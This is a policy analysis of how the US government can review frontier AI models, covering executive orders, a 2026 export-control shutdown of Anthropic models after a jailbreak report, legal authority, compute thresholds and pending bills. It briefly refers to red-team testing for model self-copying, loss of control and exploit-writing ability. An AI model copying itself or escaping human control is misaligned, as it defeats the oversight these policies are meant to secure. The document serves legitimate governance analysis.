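Anthropic concluded that Congress should legislate. It says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Anthropic already held this position before the order. Two days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research that could speed up the other three, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

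Conner wants Congress to hold hearings and then give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. Any administration that restricted a model, under that power or any other law, would have to disclose the action. Courts could review it, and Congress might be able to override it.

The Atlantic Council has a more detailed design:

- **Public criteria.** The Commerce Department would publish, and Congress would then write into law, which abilities trigger a review, how serious a flaw must be to count as an emergency, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. Some technical details could stay classified.
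- **Separate roles.** CAISI would test the models. The Commerce bureau that enforces export controls could restrict one only on the basis of a written finding from CAISI.
- **Evidence and a time limit.** Before suspending a model in public use, the executive branch would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. The suspension would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

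Under those rules the June order would probably have failed at the start, since the government had a narrow jailbreak and no public evidence of ongoing harm. Some people would count that against the proposal, because a government that must wait for ongoing harm cannot act on a warning, and the damage from a widely available hacking tool might be hard to reverse.

The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if what they disclose can lead to a shutdown. The Council therefore recommends review thresholds that do not depend on what firms volunteer. A legal duty to report would help, because a developer could no longer protect itself by staying silent, although it might still look less hard for problems it would have to report.

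Free-market groups reached the opposite conclusion, that the government should not review models before release. In May, before the order, Loesel (2026) argued this for the James Madison Institute in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, noting that Trump had scrapped President Biden's requirement that developers share safety test results and had called it one of his predecessor's most radical practices. After the shutdown, R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argued that every model, like all software, will have flaws that need patching, and questioned whether the government should be able to shut a model down each time someone reports one. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor, warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad. Anthropic's tests give that warning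 some support, since Kimi K2.7 could write the same exploit and the order did not cover it.

Opponents of review cannot end it by blocking legislation, though, because the government acted in June under existing laws. If Congress passes nothing, the Commerce Department can send another developer the same kind of letter, unless a court rules that it lacks the authority. Ending the practice would take a law that narrows that authority, so people who want no review and people who want review under clear rules both need a statute. The Atlantic Council concedes that a statute could not stop a future administration from acting differently, but a statute would give courts a standard to enforce.

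## What can a president require without Congress, and how long does it last?

The June directive bound Anthropic because it was based on export-control law. Order 14409 invokes no statute, so it can only invite developers to take part. To require developers to test their models or report the results, a president needs an existing law and must be ready to show a court that it authorizes the requirement.

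### The steel mills case

In April 1952, with the country at war in Korea and steelworkers about to strike, President Harry Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the nation's steel mills. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court held that neither the Constitution nor any statute gave Truman that power, so the order was an attempt to make law, which only Congress can do. Richards recounts that when Congress wrote the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, it considered letting the government seize plants in labour disputes but chose other procedures.

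Courts now rely most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case, which sorts a president's actions by what Congress has done about them. If Congress has authorised the action, the president's power is at its greatest and a court will presume the action lawful. If Congress has been silent, the president works in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends more on events than on theory. If Congress has ruled out the action, even by implication, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb". Jackson put the steel seizure in this last group.

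An order telling developers to hand over their models before release would fall in the twilight zone at best. The president's lawyers would appeal to national security and foreign affairs, where courts defer more to the president, but that argument has limits. In *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court refused to enforce a presidential memorandum meant to carry out a ruling of the International Court of Justice, because neither the Constitution nor Congress authorized it. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) predicts that courts would quickly stop any AI permit system that lacked plausible statutory backing, even with a Supreme Court majority that often sides with Trump.

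A president can sometimes rely on Congress's silence as authority to act. In 1915 the Supreme Court let the president withdraw public land from private claims without a statute, because Congress had known of at least 252 earlier orders of that kind and had never objected. Courts seldom accept this argument, and no such history exists for AI.

A president can also set conditions on federal contracts. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to post notices telling workers that they did not have to join a union. A similar order could require any developer that sells to the government to disclose its safety tests. It would not cover developers that choose not to sell to the government, and a court might strike it down, as an appeals court did in 1996 to an order that barred contracts with employers who permanently replaced strikers.

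When a statute gives the president a power, judges start with its wording. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld limits on entry from several countries because immigration law lets a president suspend the entry of any class of foreigners whenever their entry would harm the national interest. Because the wording was so broad, the Court declined to look closely at the president's reasons. No statute gives the president such broad power over AI models, so a president has to rely on one written for something else.

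### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to help the government get what it needed from industry during the Korean War. The act lets a president make companies put defence contracts ahead of other work, allocate materials and services, and use loans and purchases to raise production. Section 705 also lets the president require reports, take sworn testimony and inspect records and property where this is needed to administer the act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

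Presidents of both parties have applied the Defense Production Act very broadly. Trump used it in 2020 to keep meat plants open during the pandemic and in October 2026 to spend $150 million on raising fuel production. Grabow's critique for the Cato Institute, *The Defense Production Act* (2026), argues that the act has become a general-purpose tool for subsidising favoured industries under an ever wider idea of national defence. Congress did some of this widening itself by extending the act to natural hazards, terrorist attacks and other emergencies, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*.

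For AI, section 705 works best for demanding information that a company already has. When the Commerce Department proposed such a demand in the Federal Register (2024), it reasoned that makers of aircraft, satellites and security software increasingly build AI into their products, so the government must know whether the models are reliable and hard to attack. It added that officials must prepare defence manufacturers for enemies who use AI to develop weapons. A court would probably ask whether each question put to a developer serves a study of the defence industry. That link is fairly direct for a question about reliability, but takes more steps to establish for a question about whether a chatbot helps amateurs make a pathogen.

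In *Kicking the Tires*, a Lawfare article written a month before the June order, Ball and Frazier (2026) doubt that the act authorizes compulsory vetting. They describe the part containing section 705 as a "potpourri" of administrative provisions, which officials normally use to find weak points in supply chains. In their view, making a company disclose the model itself does not fit neatly under any power in the act. A government lawyer could reply that section 705 covers the inspection of "property" and that a model is property. The inspection would still have to serve the purposes of the act, and the section does not mention ordering a company to run new tests or delay a product.

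The power to allocate goods is no easier to use against a model release. A president can control how a material is distributed in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence. A company can copy a model as often as it likes, so scarcity would be hard to prove.

Section 705 also requires the government to keep what it collects confidential unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defence. A president could therefore use the act to inform officials about a model, but normally not customers, researchers or rival developers.

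In *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, a September 2026 Fox News article, Phillips (2026) reported that the act would expire that December. Trump said at the time that the act and other national-security laws already let the government rein in dangerous AI, while experts warned that nobody had tested these laws on frontier models.

### Emergency powers and export controls

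The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat regulate or block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the act only to have the Commerce Department propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer that rented their computers to train a large model. The order tied this to an existing emergency over foreign hackers. For American developers, it relied on the Defense Production Act.

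That division suggests the limits of the emergency law. A court would look for a foreign threat and a foreign party to the transaction, and a rule about what an American company must test before selling to Americans involves neither on its face. Officials could answer that any model released online also reaches foreigners. Ball and Frazier think courts would reject such a stretched reading, and they dismiss the Communications Act of 1934 for the same reason.

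Their shortlist of possible laws left out the Export Control Reform Act, which the government used five weeks later. Export controls depended on emergency powers for much of their history, but Congress gave them a lasting basis in this 2018 act. It lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with foreigners in the United States. The act doesn't require developers to test AI models, but a licence can carry conditions, and a developer with customers and staff from many countries can hardly operate without one. The act therefore gives a president more leverage over AI developers than the other two statutes do.

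In a lawsuit, the main question would be whether letting someone use a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The 2018 law exempts most of these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company cannot use that act to argue that officials acted arbitrarily or ignored the evidence. It would have to show that the department went beyond the export law or violated the Constitution, which is much harder.

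### The test case: Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) on October 30, 2023. Most of its text gave tasks to federal agencies, but section 4.2 used the Defense Production Act to place a duty on companies. Anyone developing a powerful general-purpose model, or planning to, had to keep the government informed about three things:

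- its training plans, and how it protected the training process from attackers;
- who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) and how they guarded them;
- the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and what it had done about the problems they found.

Until the government issued guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report any tests they had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and a model copying itself. This applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters.

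The order applied earlier in a model's development and more broadly than Order 14409 does. Companies had to report once they planned a training run, even if they intended the model only for internal use. The reporting duty covered biological weapons and loss of control as well as hacking.

The order was less clear about testing. Its text required developers to report the results of safety tests, although PPC Land (2026), like many press accounts, describes it as requiring them to conduct the tests. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, found it ambiguous whether a company had to test at all or only to report whatever tests it ran. CSET suggested that the order's awkward legal basis might explain the ambiguity, and that Congress could resolve the ambiguity with a statute.

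On January 26, 2024, the Commerce Department sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed to make the reporting permanent. Each quarter, a company would tell the department about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large new cluster, that it planned for the next six months. The department would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer and 14 days to correct an incomplete answer. After its first report, a company would have to keep filing until it had gone seven quarters with nothing new.

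The department estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. That is a small burden for companies of that size. Companies that failed to comply risked civil and criminal penalties, according to *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, a commentary by the law firm Hinckley Allen.

Comments on the proposal closed on October 11, 2024, and the department had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term. The administration called Biden's requirements "unnecessarily burdensome", according to PPC Land.

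The revocation ended the duty to report training runs, test results and computing clusters, and left the unfinished rule without a sponsor. The survey was the only mandatory data collection the department had announced. From the revocation until June 2026, the federal government learned about frontier models through voluntary agreements and whatever companies chose to publish.

Trump left in place an older order, 13603, that still delegates the information-gathering authority to the Commerce Department. If Congress keeps the Defense Production Act in force, a commerce secretary could send developers a new survey without asking Congress. A final rule would have been harder to remove than the order was, because the department would normally have had to take public comments again before withdrawing it. Biden's officials took more than ten months to propose the rule, and that delay mattered as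 much to the outcome as the choice to use an executive order.

### How long orders last

Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, examined nearly 6,500 executive orders signed between 1937 and January 2021. Excluding ceremonial orders, such as those closing offices for a holiday, they found that 74% had never been revoked. An order had an 11% chance of being revoked in the next full presidential term. That chance rose by about 4.5 percentage points if the next president came from the other party, and by about 3 points if the order was signed while one party controlled both the White House and Congress.

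Lowande and Poznansky built on Thrower's *The Political Determinants of Executive Order Longevity* (2017), which examined every order that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. Thrower used survival analysis, a method for estimating what affects how long things last, and found that an order's life depends partly on features fixed at its signing and partly on later changes in the political climate. According to Lowande and Poznansky, Thrower's explanation is that presidents who face a hostile Congress sign more moderate orders, which their successors have less reason to undo.

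Trump signed Order 14409 while Republicans held both chambers, so it lacks that protection. If a Democrat wins in 2028, both risk factors will apply. Even after adding their effects to the 11% baseline, the chance that the next president would revoke the order within a term is less than one in five.

That figure is probably too low for this order. Lowande and Poznansky found that presidents had revoked 21% of orders that directly disposed of government property or staff, such as by selling land or releasing secrets, but 30% of the rest. Order 14409 sets up a process, which a successor can stop without recovering anything. They also counted only formal revocations. Officials can stop acting on an order that is still formally in force, and a voluntary scheme would be especially easy to abandon this way.

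Presidents have also begun to revoke their predecessors' orders faster. Biden revoked more than 60 in the first 100 days of his term, compared with 14 for Trump in 2017, according to Quartz's *Biden's first 100 days had more executive orders than Trump*. The NCLA, a legal advocacy group critical of Biden's use of executive power, counted 62 for Biden, 12 for Trump, nine for Barack Obama and five for George W. Bush. In January 2025 Trump revoked decades-old orders, including a 1965 order on equal employment opportunity and President Bill Clinton's 1994 order on environmental justice, according to Littler's *Rescinded Order Tracker*. Lowande and Poznansky had cited Clinton's environmental justice policy as one that two hostile presidents had failed to end.

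Presidents reverse some policies each time the White House changes party. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) traces George H. W. Bush's notice to union workers, which Clinton cancelled in 1993, George W. Bush restored in 2001 and Obama cancelled again in 2009. Other policies survive because both parties want some version of them. Presidents since Gerald Ford have ordered agencies to weigh the economic effects of new rules, and Clinton's order kept many basic features of Ronald Reagan's.

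Executive oversight of AI may or may not last from one president to the next. Trump revoked Biden's reporting duty and 16 months later set up a voluntary scheme with a similar aim, so presidents of both parties have wanted to see powerful models early. But the two schemes had different triggers, covered different dangers and ran through different agencies, so a developer that had built its procedures around the first would have had to start again for the second. Presidents also reverse themselves: about 29% of all revoked orders were revoked by the president who signed them.

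### How statutes wear out

Lowande and Poznansky point out that political scientists have not directly compared how long executive orders and statutes last. Repealing a statute is harder than revoking an order, but a law can lose much of its force without being repealed.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the law behind the administration's clearinghouse, was written to last ten years, and its latest short extension ends on December 11, 2026. Thirty-five business associations want a ten-year extension, which the House included in its annual defence bill. The Senate's version of that bill had stalled, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Defense Production Act, another of the statutes most useful to a president on AI, is due to expire the same month.

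A president can also decline to enforce a law. In 2024 Congress barred app stores from carrying TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law. On the day Trump revoked Order 14110, he told the Justice Department not to enforce the TikTok law for 75 days, and he later extended the pause several times. A president who disliked an AI disclosure law could do the same. Yet Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their stores for weeks, until the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not be liable. An unenforced statute can still influence companies because a later administration might enforce it, whereas a revoked order leaves nothing to enforce.

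Exceptions can do similar damage. In a law for the 2019 fiscal year, Congress told defence suppliers to stop using certain sensitive materials from China. According to RealClearDefense's *Congress Must Keep China Out of Our Defense Supply Chains* (2026), an opinion article by supporters of the ban, suppliers put off compliance and then lobbied for more time, and the Pentagon kept granting waivers. In July 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to stop most of those waivers from January 2027. The statute needed this executive order to take full effect.

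A president cannot use an executive order to spend money that Congress has not provided, and a statute that gives an agency a job without a budget may achieve little. CAISI has about $20 million a year. If a law required it to read every developer's test results without increasing its budget, developers might submit reports that nobody checked.

Courts can narrow a law as well. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), the Supreme Court read the Clean Water Act of 1972 to cover far fewer wetlands than the government had protected under it, although Congress had not changed the relevant words. A disclosure law that left terms such as "release" or "safety test" undefined would be open to similar narrowing. A law can also become outdated as technology changes, and Congress would then need to amend it.

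### The case for locking in the June order

Some supporters of the June order want Congress to make it law so that it lasts. Paul Steidler of the Lexington Institute, a Virginia think tank, had welcomed Trump's decision in May to shelve the stricter draft. In *The Many AI Guardrails We Already Have and the Best Way Forward*, he argued that laws are "highly preferable" to orders because they let companies plan, and that Congress should write them in public after hearing sworn testimony.

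Steidler's *Beware of Today's Executive Order on AI Vanishing Without Legislation* made the case for a statute more urgently once the voluntary framework was in place. Steidler warned that without one, some developers would eventually get round the framework, and later presidents would revoke it and might impose unreasonable restrictions in its place. Steidler also called for more money for CAISI. According to the article, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July that he agreed with its chairman that CAISI's budget should rise to $100 million a year.

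A statute would address the concern that a president could revoke the framework, but it would reach developers who prefer not to take part only if it made participation mandatory. Congress would also have trouble enacting a framework whose text the administration refuses to publish, although it can approve an existing order indirectly. In 1997, the Supreme Court held that Congress had ratified a 1923 order on Alaskan oil lands by acknowledging it in a later law.

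The steel case bears on Steidler's fear of harsher restrictions. If Congress set out a procedure for reviewing AI models, a president who ignored it and commanded developers directly would be acting against a choice Congress had made, as Truman was. Even a mild statute could therefore limit a president more than having no statute would. It would not automatically limit the export-control power, because a president using that power could claim Congress's permission. To limit that power too, Congress would have to amend the export law or state that the new procedure is the only way to hold back a model.

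## Can a statute keep pace with AI?

A statute outlasts an executive order because it is harder to change, which is also why sceptics object to AI legislation. AI companies release new frontier models every few weeks or months, while Congress can leave a technical law unchanged for decades. Frazier (2025), in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI Congress Must Act*, argued that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act contain "rigid definitions and thresholds" that will probably not hold up as AI develops in unpredictable ways. Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, still wants Congress to legislate, partly to override such state laws. Under Frazier's proposal, CAISI or a similar body would first collect evidence about AI projects, and lawmakers would use it to write later rules.

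Some politicians who accept regulation share the worry. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53 that covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million. In his veto message, which CSIS quotes, he warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

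### How the 10^26 threshold ages

Computing is getting cheaper, so a fixed compute threshold covers more developers over time, including smaller ones. Training is also getting more efficient, which has the opposite effect because a capable model can then stay below the threshold.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, use a simple formula to turn operations into dollars:

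cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak speed × share of peak achieved × 3,600 seconds) × price per chip-hour

These cost estimates assume a chip that can perform 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, a training run that achieves 15% to 35% of that speed, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At the middle of both ranges, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 112 million chip-hours and costs about $250 million. Across the full ranges, the cost runs from about $120 million to $560 million.

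Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that AI chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023. If that continues and rental prices follow, the cost of reaching the threshold will fall quickly.

| Year | Middle estimate for a run of 10^26 operations | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $250 million | $120–560 million |
| 2028 | $114 million | $54–253 million |
| 2030 | $51 million | $24–114 million |
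| 2036 | $4.7 million | $2–10 million |

By 2036, a start-up could afford a training run that only a few companies can pay for now. But the final run is only part of the cost. Denain and Wu found that final runs accounted for 10% to 23% of what three AI companies spent on computing for research and development. California and New York also exempt smaller companies from their heaviest duties, which apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Without a revenue test, a duty would reach more small developers as costs fell.

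Forecasters expected the number of covered models to grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. But in May 2026, according to CSIS, Epoch AI's list had only three: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Some of the gap may be due to missing data, since Epoch AI can count a model only if it can estimate the computation used to train it. Developers had also learned to get more capability from less computation.

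*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an online essay, gathers three estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls roughly three- to fourfold each year. At the slower rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. With cheaper chips as well, the cost of matching that model would fall from $250 million to about $13 million in two years, and developers who matched it would not cross the threshold.

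Developers who are catching up may move faster still. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a group that campaigns against dangerous AI development, tracked the least training compute used to reach each level of ability and found that it fell 60-fold each year. That figure depends partly on weights the author chose by judgement.

GPT-5 is a real example of this. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that developers used to use about 100 times as much computation for pre-training, when a model learns from a large body of data, as for post-training, which refines it. New methods for teaching models to reason then made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training could get the same result with $20 million, while still spending $2 million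 on post-training. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 at coding and search with less training computation, but it is missing from the list of three, so the threshold apparently covered only the weaker model. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs for its next generation, which would put its flagship models above the threshold again, but not the cheaper models that copy them.

A developer can also add computation when people use the model, by letting it reason for longer or having it produce many answers and pick the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, illustrates the effect with a hypothetical ability that needs 10^26 training operations if the model answers once but only 10^24 if it gets much more computation per answer. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), noted that many such techniques stop helping after a point. Ord suggested keeping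 the 10^26 threshold for most models and setting a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for those that developers have trained to benefit from extra computation in use.

Order 14409 avoids these problems because it defines covered models by their hacking ability. Ansari still considers computing thresholds useful as a first screen, because developers know roughly how many operations training will use before it starts, whereas nobody can measure a model's ability until it exists.

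### A law that Congress left alone for 40 years

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 to let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate industrial chemicals. The act let companies keep selling the roughly 62,000 chemicals already on the market without a routine safety review. To make a company test one, the EPA first had to show that it might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in large quantities and many people came into contact with it. That was hard to do without test results. In the law's first three decades, the agency required tests on fewer than 200 of those chemicals and restricted five.

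The act also told the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" way to control a dangerous chemical. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on asbestos, a known cause of cancer, and issued it in 1989. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, partly because the EPA had not properly weighed milder measures. Congress took another 25 years to remove the "least burdensome" wording and require the agency to evaluate existing chemicals on a schedule. In 2024 the EPA banned the last type of asbestos still in use.

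Science advanced in those 40 years, but the law's main fault was that it gave the agency too little power from the start, and rulemaking could not add more. An AI statute would repeat the mistake if officials needed evidence of danger before they could ask for safety tests. The act's weakness doesn't show that Congress should have passed nothing, because the act did make companies notify the EPA 90 days before they manufactured a new chemical. But it did not make them test the chemical first, and most notices arrived without health data.

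### How a statute can adapt

Congress can write a disclosure duty into law and let an agency fill in the details. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan took this approach in their June draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would let the Commerce Department set the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of the safety documents that developers publish. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers this rulemaking power the draft's main advantage over the state laws, because no state agency can match the federal government's experience with complex rules. But the law's effectiveness would depend on how Commerce administers it, and Bullock doubts that Commerce Secretary Lutnick would make AI safety a priority.

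An agency could also update the threshold. The European Union's AI Office can apply the EU's strictest rules to a model below its threshold of 10^25 operations. California legislators considered and dropped a weaker version for SB 53, which would have let the attorney general propose covering smaller developers but required a new law to do it. The July version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let a new Commerce official raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, which lists no power to lower them. The official could therefore exempt small developers as training got cheaper, but could not cover an efficient model trained with less computing than the threshold.

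An agency with the power to raise the threshold would still face a hard choice. Epoch AI says the computation used to train frontier models grows fivefold each year, so the agency would have to raise the threshold just as fast to keep covering only the leading models. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 will still be able to in 2029, even if it is far behind the leading models by then. Raising the threshold makes sense for the public only if defences have improved in the meantime.

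Another method is to require each developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers can then change their tests as the science changes, without waiting for anyone to amend a rule. But each company sets its own standard. Bullock points out that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms. The July FRONTIER Act would address this by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks.

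Outside auditors can apply judgement where a fixed rule would go out of date. Under the July bill, the largest developers would hire an independent verification organization, a private auditor licensed by the government, to judge whether their precautions were adequate. Bullock warns that auditors who depend on AI companies for their fees will compete to be the least troublesome, unless the government licenses them and polices conflicts of interest. Illinois requires audits but gave no agency explicit power to write such rules for auditors. Under the June federal draft, a developer might have complied by hiring an auditor and handing over its records, even if it then ignored the auditor's advice.

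Emergency powers deal with dangers that nobody foresaw when Congress wrote the law. The July bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model, including one that a company uses only internally, if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. The 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's models would have fitted within the time limit, but a report of one narrow jailbreak would probably not have met the bill's test. That test requires a foreseeable risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Federal officials could restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure, but they could still try to restrict one on other grounds, such as foreign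 policy.

An expiry date forces Congress to revisit a law, but it also favors whoever would gain if the law ended. When the June draft's three-year block on state AI laws ended, states could have legislated again, so AI companies would have had a reason to ask Congress for a new law. If developers' duties expired instead, companies that disliked those duties could wait for them to end. Congress may also miss the date by accident, as it did in 2025 with the law that protects companies that share information about cyber threats.

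### What the Supreme Court's recent decisions change

Most of these tools depend on an agency, and the Supreme Court has limited what agencies can do with vague authority. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to base its limits on the "best system of emission reduction". In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that this phrase was not enough to authorise a plan to cut carbon emissions by making power companies shift from coal to cleaner sources, which would have restructured the energy market. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance must point to clear permission from Congress.

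Two years later, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Court overturned *Chevron* deference, a 1984 rule that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means. They can consider the agency's reading, and they give it more weight if the agency has reasoned carefully and kept to the same view over time, but they need not follow it.

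Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, have no doubt that the major questions doctrine would apply to a federal approval system for AI models, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. They conclude that no existing agency has the authority to run one. A disclosure rule is less likely to trigger the doctrine. For example, the quarterly reports the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have taken companies too little time to restructure an industry. A court might still see any general regulation of AI as politically important.

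Congress can still delegate under both decisions. In *Loper Bright* the Court accepted that a statute can expressly empower an agency to define a term or fill in details, and that judges should then check only that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. Lawmakers who want flexibility therefore have to write it into the statute. If a statute tells an official to "define and periodically revise" the threshold for a frontier model, a later change should stand. If it lets the official only "increase" the threshold, a court would probably strike down a decrease, even if the agency had excellent evidence about small models.

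The same problem affects the auditing rules. The June draft would have allowed "any other rules reasonably necessary" to run the system of auditors. The agency might have tried to use that phrase to make developers fix problems that auditors found. Bullock expects courts to be sceptical of that reading and wants Congress to write the power into the text.

Clear wording also protects developers, who can tell from the statute what the agency may ask of them and can sue if it goes further. Even with clear authority, the agency must have good reasons and supporting research for each threshold it sets, because judges can set aside a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or contradicted its own evidence.

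### The timetables compared

Order 14409 required much of its work within 30 or 60 days. The bills allow longer.

| Measure | Time allowed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14409, cyber clearinghouse | 30 days | White House announced it after 42 days |
| Order 14409, voluntary framework | 60 days | Officials dated the text day 59 |
| Biden's Order 14110, compulsory survey of developers | 90 days | Commerce Department sent it on day 88 |
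| Rule to make those reports permanent | No deadline | Unfinished when Trump revoked the order on day 448 |
| FRONTIER Act (July version), three sets of rules | 180 days | Not enacted |
| SAFE AI Act, most measures | 18 months | Not enacted |

If frontier training runs keep growing fivefold a year, the largest would be about 1.3 times as large as today's after 60 days, 2.2 times after 180 days and 11 times after 18 months. Tests that an agency began drafting when the SAFE AI Act passed could be out of date before the act's duties took effect. If Congress passed the act in June 2027, most of it would take effect in December 2028, weeks before the next president took office.

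Even 180 days may be optimistic. According to Mark and Scher, the White House can take up to 90 days to review a draft rule, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second White House review can take another 90. Those steps could take up to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule or answer the comments. Collecting the same information from ten or more companies also requires approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher list steps for that approval that total 268 days, although some could overlap with the rulemaking.

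Congress can shorten the process by exempting a rule from White House review, setting a deadline that leaves no time for that review, or waiving public comment. Agencies can also skip the comment period for "good cause", such as an emergency. Courts read that exception narrowly, but an appeals court accepted it for rules that let officials revoke the licences of pilots who posed a security risk, even though the rules were issued more than a year after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Each shortcut removes a chance for people outside the agency to catch mistakes.

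The order was quick mainly because it imposed no binding requirements on developers. A statute could set up a voluntary scheme just as fast. Executive action can also bind companies quickly, as Biden's survey and the letter to Anthropic did, but only under powers that Congress has already granted. A statute could bind companies about as quickly if Congress wrote the first requirements into it, effective immediately, and let the agency refine them later.

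### The cost of fast changes

Each change in the government's approach burdens developers. Since October 2023 they have faced mandatory reporting, a proposal to make it permanent, its sudden end, a voluntary review scheme, an export-control order and an accord with dates added later. Even when there was a draft to read, they could not be sure what was coming. The Next Web described the review in the draft order that Trump abandoned in May 2026 as mandatory, while IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described it as voluntary.

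Companies make commitments that last longer than these policies. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. A developer that started one when Biden signed his order in October 2023 would still have been building it when Trump revoked the order, and would have opened it with no federal rules on frontier models. Executive flexibility helps such a company when a president removes a burden, but it also lets a president impose a new one overnight.

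In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but objects to doing it without published criteria or firm timelines. For decades, export-control rules have listed technical limits, such as the length of an encryption key, so that companies could work out their obligations while the government kept its assessment methods secret. De Mooy suggests a similar public threshold for AI models, which officials could update as the technology changed. They could publish one under the existing order without waiting for Congress, but the order does not require them to.

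The slow steps of rulemaking also give companies warning. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports and gave developers 30 days to object before any duty took effect. By contrast, in June 2026 Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply with the department's letter.

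## What would the bills before Congress require?

Proposals in Congress, none of which has become law, range from a voluntary federal testing programme to a permanent ban on superintelligence. Most of the detailed bills would require developers to disclose what they know about a model's dangers, and several would also let officials keep a model off the market.

### Voluntary testing in a statute

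Representatives Obernolte and Trahan put a version of the executive order's approach into their June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a voluntary federal testing programme for companies' foundation models (the large general-purpose models that underlie many products), AI agents, and robots that run on foundation models. The draft would also write CAISI into law. The office exists now only because Commerce Secretary Lutnick created it, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

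This programme would be open to more products than Order 14409, which covers only models that are unusually good at hacking, but companies could still choose not to take part. Obernolte and Trahan left both the programme and the CAISI provision out of the shorter bill they introduced in July.

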